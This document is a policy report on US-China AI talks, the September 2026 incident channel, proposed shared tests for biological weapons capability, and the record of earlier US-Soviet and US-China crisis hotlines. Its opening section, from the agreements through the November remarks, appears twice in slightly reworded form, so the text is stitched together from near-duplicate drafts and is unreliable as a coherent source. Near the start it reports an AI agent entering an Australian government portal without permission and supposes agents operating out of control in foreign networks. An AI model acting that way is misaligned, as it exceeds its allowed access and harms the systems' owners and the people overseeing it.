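# US-China cooperation on AI risk: incident hotlines and shared tests for biological weapons capability

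## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a line for warning each other about accidents and other serious events involving artificial intelligence, and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments have put the warning line in writing. The two countries lead the world in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Officials and analysts have also discussed testing these models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but a shared biological test is still a proposal from analysts.

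### A warning line and a test

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision) from the US company OpenAI got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia is an American ally and could ask what was going on. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether somebody in Washington ordered the American system's intrusion. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November and thought it unclear how either government would assure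 the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

An incident channel is a standing line that two governments use to inform and reassure each other about AI incidents. If American officials learned that a company's AI agents were operating out of control in Chinese networks, or that someone had stolen a powerful model, they could use it to tell their Chinese counterparts what happened, whether they know the cause, and what they are doing to stop it. Such notifications are voluntary, unlike the reports a company must make to its own regulator. The press often calls the channel a hotline, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone", but it does not have to be a telephone line.

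A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Testers may ask the model expert questions. They may also give two groups of people the same task, one with access to the model and the other with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. A developer or a government can set a threshold in advance, which is the level of tested capability at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply.

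People discuss incident hotlines and shared tests together because hotlines are used after something has gone wrong and tests are run before a model reaches the public. A hotline is worth having however good the tests are, since a model may behave differently once users connect it to other software, or be stolen before its release. Tests are also worth having alongside a hotline, especially for biology, because a warning that arrives after someone has released a pathogen comes very late. Shared tests could also make the warnings more useful. If one government reports that a model has been stolen, the other learns little unless the two have a common way of describing what the model can do, which shared tests could supply.

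Diplomats would call the channel a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other without limiting their arms or technology. Exchanging testing methods also fits that description, at least as long as no one has to withhold a model because of the results.

### From Woodside to Washington

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and China Daily reported that both sides called the talks "constructive". The Americans sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A second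 round seemed likely that summer. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, and the Chinese press release pointed to another AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024).

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this one-sentence commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It is narrow and sets up no inspections or other means of checking compliance. Still, Asia Society, writing before the present talks began, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

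The subject came back under President Donald Trump in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into software, raised the administration's interest in AI risk. Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At that stage the two sides had agreed only to talk. Both governments were worried about misuse of the technology by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has also spoken of a protocol on such non-state actors.

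The talks began in New York on 20 September, alongside a trade negotiation. Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired them, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on a Taiwanese news site. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the official Chinese description of the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", with little detail. Berkowitz is more specific, reporting that Bessent focused that weekend on getting the incident channel set up.

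Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism. Responsibility for the talks has since moved from diplomats and security officials to the officials who negotiate tariffs and soybean purchases. These trade officials meet often, which helps, but they also have other disputes to deal with.

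Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews quotes him as proposing, at the leaders' meeting on the 24th, that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and together guard against misuse of the technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on the 25th that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet containing the agreement, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, followed on the 26th.

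### Two texts and two names

Each government has its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes both AI passages, which are short enough to compare point by point.

| Point | White House, 25 September 2026 | State Council, 26 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue |
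| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages match in substance. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so both apparently count the New York meeting as the first. Both also omit the same details. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end. Either government could comply fully and still never send a warning, because both have agreed only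 to set up the channel.

The American and Chinese accounts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" and has replaced the whole term with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to replace the old term with the new one, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the State Council's English passage uses "AI" throughout, as does the state news agency's bulletin from the same day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

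Each government has kept using its own word for the technology, whatever the two presidents said to each other in the room. In November, Bessent spoke in New York of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", but Xinhua's report of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), replaced the word with "artificial intelligence". VOA, the US government's own broadcaster, writes "SI" and notes that most people call it AI.

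The administration plainly uses "superintelligence" (SI) as another word for AI, but the choice of term may matter a little. Researchers have long used it more narrowly, for a system that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Under that definition, an "SI incident" could exclude a mishap with an ordinary model, which is the kind most likely to happen. The difference is probably only one of wording, but whoever drafts a definition of "incident" for both sides to sign will first have to settle what SI covers.

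### What officials added in November

Bessent gave the fullest official account so far on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American body that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also mentioned the incident channel, which is meant to let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

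That last phrase is the closest any official has come to a definition, though it is a paraphrase of the official's words. It suggests that each government would be responsible for the models made in its own country, no matter who runs them.

Bessent's remark about testing is the closest that either government has come to shared tests for biological weapons capability. But two governments can exchange best practices by describing how they test, without running the same tests, sharing results or accepting each other's findings. Bessent also did not name any specific area of risk, and biological weapons do not appear in the AI passages of the September texts or in the reported parts of his speech. The Straits Times lists bioweapons among the risks that both countries share, but only as background to the talks. Neither government has promised to jointly test models for biological risk.

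Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). Back in Washington the next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his descriptions of the agreement differed in scope. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human involved. The first version would cover even a drone's choice of flight path, while the other two might cover very little of what armies now use AI for.

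VOA reported that the understanding was not in any written statement after the talks, so there is no text to show which he meant. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. The Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asked whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would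 monitor it.

The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The 2026 understanding would cover far more, but the only detailed account of it comes from a television interview with one side's finance minister. I would rely much more heavily on the 2024 statement.

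## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a line for warning each other about accidents and other serious events involving artificial intelligence, and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments have put the warning line in writing. The two countries lead the world in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Officials and analysts have also discussed testing these models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but a shared biological test is still a proposal from analysts.

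### A warning line and a test

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision) from the US company OpenAI got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia is an American ally and could ask what was going on. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American system and had to guess whether somebody in Washington ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November and thought it unclear how either government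 would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

An incident channel is a standing line between two governments for reassuring each other about AI incidents. If American officials learned that a company's AI agents were operating out of control in Chinese networks, or that someone had stolen a powerful model, they would tell their Chinese counterparts what had happened, whether they knew the cause, and what they were doing to stop it. Such notifications are voluntary, unlike the reports a company must make to its own regulator. The press often calls the channel a hotline, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone", but the channel need not be a telephone line.

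A capability test is a structured trial of whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Testers may ask the model expert-level questions. They may also give two groups of people the same task, one with the model and the other with only the internet. The difference in their results, called uplift, is how much more people achieve with the model. A developer or a government can set a threshold in advance, which is the level of tested capability at which stronger safeguards should apply.

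People discuss incident hotlines and shared tests together because hotlines are used after something has gone wrong and tests before a model reaches the public. Hotlines are worth having however good the tests are, because tests miss some problems, a model may behave differently once users connect it to other software, and a model can be stolen before its release. Hotlines can't replace tests either, especially in biology, where a warning sent after someone has released a pathogen comes very late. Shared tests could also give the two governments a common way to describe what a model can do. Without one, a government learns little from being told that one of the other country's models has been stolen.

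Diplomats would call the channel a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other without limiting their arms or technology. Exchanging testing methods also fits this description, as long as no one has to hold back a model because of the results.

### From Woodside to Washington

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and China Daily reported that both sides called the talks "constructive". The US sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A second round seemed likely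 after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted that the Chinese press release pointed to another AI dialogue.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this one-sentence statement in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow and provides no inspections or other means of checking compliance. Still, Asia Society, writing before the present talks began, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

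The subject returned under President Donald Trump in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic that was unusually skilled at breaking into software, raised his administration's interest in AI risk. Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They had agreed to nothing further at that stage. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has also spoken of a protocol on such non-state actors.

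The talks began on 20 September in New York, alongside a trade negotiation. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired them, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on a Taiwanese news site. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the official Chinese description of the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is too general to show what was discussed. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused that weekend on setting up the incident channel.

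Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism. The description shows that responsibility for the talks has moved from the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks to the officials who negotiate tariffs and soybean purchases. It helps that these officials meet often, but they also disagree about other things.

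During his state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi proposed at the leaders' meeting on the 24th that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and jointly guard against misuse of the technology, in remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews. The White House published a fact sheet containing the agreement late on 25 September, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, followed on the 26th. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on the 25th before the fact sheet appeared, said that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

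### Two texts and two names

Each government has its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both, which are short enough to compare point by point.

| Point | White House, 25 September 2026 | State Council, 26 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue |
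| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts match in substance. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both apparently count the New York meeting as the first. Both also leave out the same details. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. On incidents, the governments have agreed only to set up the channel, so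 either could comply fully without ever sending a warning.

The US and Chinese accounts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term AI and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term in place of the old one, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Official Chinese texts in English show no sign of this. The State Council's passage and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin the state news agency published the same day, both use "AI" throughout.

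The two governments were still using different terms in November. Bessent spoke in New York of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", but Xinhua's report of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), described it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, writes "SI" and adds a note that most people call it AI.

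The use of "superintelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" may matter a little. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Under that definition, an "SI incident" could exclude an accident with an ordinary model, which is the most likely kind. The administration clearly uses SI to mean AI, so the difference is probably only in wording. But anyone drafting a definition of "incident" for both sides to accept will first have to settle what SI covers.

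### What officials added in November

Bessent gave the fullest official account so far on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American body that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he also said the incident channel should let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. This wording is only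 a paraphrase, but it gives a first hint of what "incident" might mean. It suggests that each government would answer for the models made in its own country, whoever was running them.

The remark about testing is the closest either government has come to agreeing on shared tests for biological weapons capability, but it is still some way from that. Governments can exchange best practices by describing how they test, without running the same tests, sharing results or accepting each other's findings. Bessent also named no specific area of risk. Biological weapons do not appear in the AI passages of the September texts or in either of these reports of his speech. The Straits Times lists them among the risks both countries share, but only as background to the talks. Neither those passages nor the speech, as reported, includes a plan to jointly test models for biological risk.

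Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described its scope inconsistently. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then says that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover even a drone's choice of flight path, while the later two might cover very little of what armies now use AI for.

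No agreed text shows which he meant, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. The Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asked whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or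 how anyone would monitor it.

The Lima statement, which both governments put in writing, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The later Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but it is less firm because the detail comes from a television interview with one side's finance minister.

Trump's own remarks are even harder to build on. After Shenzhen, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). He has not said what the guardrails are. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he may see a deal between two leaders as different from regulation by an international body.

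### Agreed, said and proposed

People outside government have made detailed proposals. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary, narrow channel between the two countries only, which officials would maintain through routine exchanges. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, names cyber risks and biological misuse by non-state actors as the logical places to start. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises.

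None of this is binding, and reporters can easily confuse it with what the governments have accepted. The table sorts the main items by status.

| Item | Standing | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In writing, both governments | November 2024 | Asia Society |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | In writing, both governments | 25 and 26 September 2026 | ChinaTechNews |
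| Incident channel | In writing, both governments; no definition of "incident" | 25 and 26 September 2026 | ChinaTechNews |
| Use of the name "super intelligence" by both sides | In writing, Washington only | 25 September 2026 | Berkowitz |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Said by Bessent, as an expectation | 10 November 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Said by Bessent; Beijing speaks only of "human control" in general | 20 November 2026 | VOA |
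| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Said by Trump, without detail | November 2026 | Frudd |
| Rules for running the channel | Proposed by analysts | 2026 | Logogram |
| Joint work against biological misuse by non-state actors | Proposed by analysts | 2026 | Tsinghua CISS |
| Technical exchanges on safety evaluation | Proposed by analysts | 2026 | AI Safety in China |

### Where things stood in early December

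The September texts promised another exchange by or in November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and were preparing for the exchange through the trade consultations. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the dialogue as due that month. An Associated Press story from the first days of December, WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, covers the year's meetings between the two presidents and doesn't mention an AI exchange, but the omission proves little because the story is about the business climate. These sources support saying only that the two sides had scheduled the November exchange, and the exact day comes from UDN alone.

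There is no evidence yet that the channel works. Bessent spoke on 10 November of establishing it but, VOA noted, did not say whether it was operational. Another product of the September visit gives some idea of the pace. Beijing disclosed after the visit that the two militaries were drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents. In November they were still working on it, slowly, amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). This was despite having experienced people on both sides, who held two days of crisis-communication talks in Washington early that month and met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

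Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 3 December, The Korea Times reported that the meeting was only days away. Neither the Reuters report on Bessent's speech in The Straits Times nor the Associated Press story carried by WPXI mentions an AI item on the meeting's agenda.

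## How existing crisis lines work and when they went unanswered

The September 2026 texts set up a line for AI incidents but do not say when either government should use it. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed only in 1971 on a list of events that called for a message. Proposals for an AI channel borrow heavily from these US-Soviet arrangements. However, the existing lines between the United States and China are a better guide to whether anyone in Beijing would answer, and their record in crises is poor.

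### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages travelled dangerously slowly. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had to hand his cables to a telegraph runner and hope that he went straight to the office. The 1963 link gave the two governments a permanent connection, which used telegraph circuits rather than telephones, according to the annex to the agreement published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean, according to the official history in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963). The link was used again in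 the 1973 war, and the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971) came out of the strategic arms talks and set out the hotline's purpose. Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. These duties apply only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so the government holding the information decides whether it has to share it. Each side must also announce missile launches in advance if they will go beyond its own territory towards the other. In less clear cases, a government may send or request information but doesn't have to. Urgent messages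 go mainly over the hotline, and the rest can go by any route.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 works without a hotline. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years when Washington proposed talks in 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach a deal. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion out of the political limelight. The U.S. Naval Institute considers that a deal was possible only because the Soviets gave way on fixed distances between ships and accepted general rules of conduct instead. According to the FAS summary, the agreement generally requires three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the two navies meet every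 year to review them.

Those meetings were tested in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for such incidents, and that the Soviets could treat a delay as a breach. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the delegation went but declined the lavish social programme. In 1983 the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, who was not a neutral witness but was no friend of the Soviet navy either, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices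 stopped". He added that the US had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the two sides to use them to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents of nuclear terrorism as well, but the governments set up only a secure message service for notifications that other treaties required. The American centre now serves 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners. Its staff translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies concerned, and American and Russian operators test the line between them every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

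Nearly all the traffic is routine. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American centre sent 1,182 notifications under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891, or between five and six a day in total. Service and miscellaneous messages never exceeded 27 in any year from 2017 to 2022. Cyber notifications, the existing message type most similar to a warning about an AI model, totalled 26 over those six years. Much of the routine traffic has since stopped because New START, the largest source of messages, expired on 5 February 2026, as the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* records. The duty to announce missile launches rests partly on a separate agreement from 1988.

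### The lines between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a leaders' hotline at their 1997 Washington summit, and it opened the next year. Clinton said it would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", a phrase the Los Angeles Times recalled with some irony in *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999).

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, is more like the yearly naval reviews with Moscow than a hotline. Officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. They have lately met about every six months, in Hawaii in November 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact*), in Hawaii again in late May 2026, and in Shanghai this November.

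The Defense Telephone Link, for calls between the two militaries, followed in 2008. A call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram, the newsletter of researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). That is far too long if an AI agent is moving through a power grid, though it might do for a planned conversation between defence ministers.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would respond in good time to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would review how well this worked, and a hotline would handle problems with the requests. The arrangement served investigators, who can wait longer for a reply than officials can in the first hour of an attack.

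The most recent development is a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries were still drafting in early December. China's foreign ministry said on 26 September that the two sides had agreed to sign it (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Anonymous sources told the South China Morning Post that China was keen to conclude the text, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed over its scope. One source doubted that the American side would commit to anything even "minimally useful", according to the Spanish version in ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026). Less than a year earlier, American officials had told their Chinese counterparts that they wanted a wider range of military communications, according to the U.S. Department of War's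 *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

### Five crises

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to say that it was a mistake. Jiang refused his calls for several days and suspended military contacts, according to War on the Rocks. Jiang did eventually talk to Clinton, although people often cite this as the hotline call that nobody answered, as Logogram does. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) records a conversation on the night of 14 May, at Clinton's request, in which Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation. The call did not repair relations. Talks on human rights, already faltering, all but ended, as the Los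 Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions* reported.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, US officials said that neither the People's Liberation Army nor the foreign ministry returned their calls, and the ambassador waited 12 hours to see anyone at the ministry. Logogram says the unanswered calls went over the leaders' hotline, while the Council mentions only high-level calls to the army and the ministry. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which covered this type of accident, had been in force for three years.

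**The reassurance call, 2020.** Before the American presidential election, US defence officials learned that the PLA feared a surprise attack in October. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming and that he would call first if one were. Ruhl says Milley reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link. This is the best public case of a US-China line calming a dangerous moment, though Ruhl's account is second-hand. It differs from the other cases in that nobody had died, Beijing had suffered no public insult, and Milley was offering reassurance that the Chinese side badly wanted.

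Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China cancelled several military dialogues in response, and the Defense Telephone Link went unused. Sources disagree on whether Beijing also suspended the link. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, summarising the South China Morning Post, says that it did, and that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to unfreeze it. Logogram says that China left the link dormant but never formally suspended it. The second account is more convincing, because the Chinese foreign ministry's list of countermeasures, published on 5 August, included meetings, such as those under the MMCA, but no telephone line.

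In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry publicly confirmed the refusal and said the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. A few days later Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that his department was still trying to open more lines and that "the PLA is not answering that call" (Fortune, 2023).

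Beijing has been willing to suspend talks by announcement, as it did in 1999 and 2022, but it has usually left phone lines in place and not answered them. This is easier to reverse because nobody has to negotiate a restart. But callers can't tell in advance whether the silence will last an hour or a year, and they can't find out by testing the equipment.

### Why Beijing did not pick up

Chinese officials have mostly attributed the silence to earlier US actions. In 2021, after reports that Austin was seeking contact with a senior Chinese general, the defence ministry's spokesperson Tan Kefei said that the US shouldn't claim to want a hotline while "boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". The Carnegie Endowment (2021), which quotes him, found that Chinese experts were more divided and that some saw real value in military exchanges. Fortune describes a broader suspicion among Chinese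 leaders that a hotline lets Americans talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

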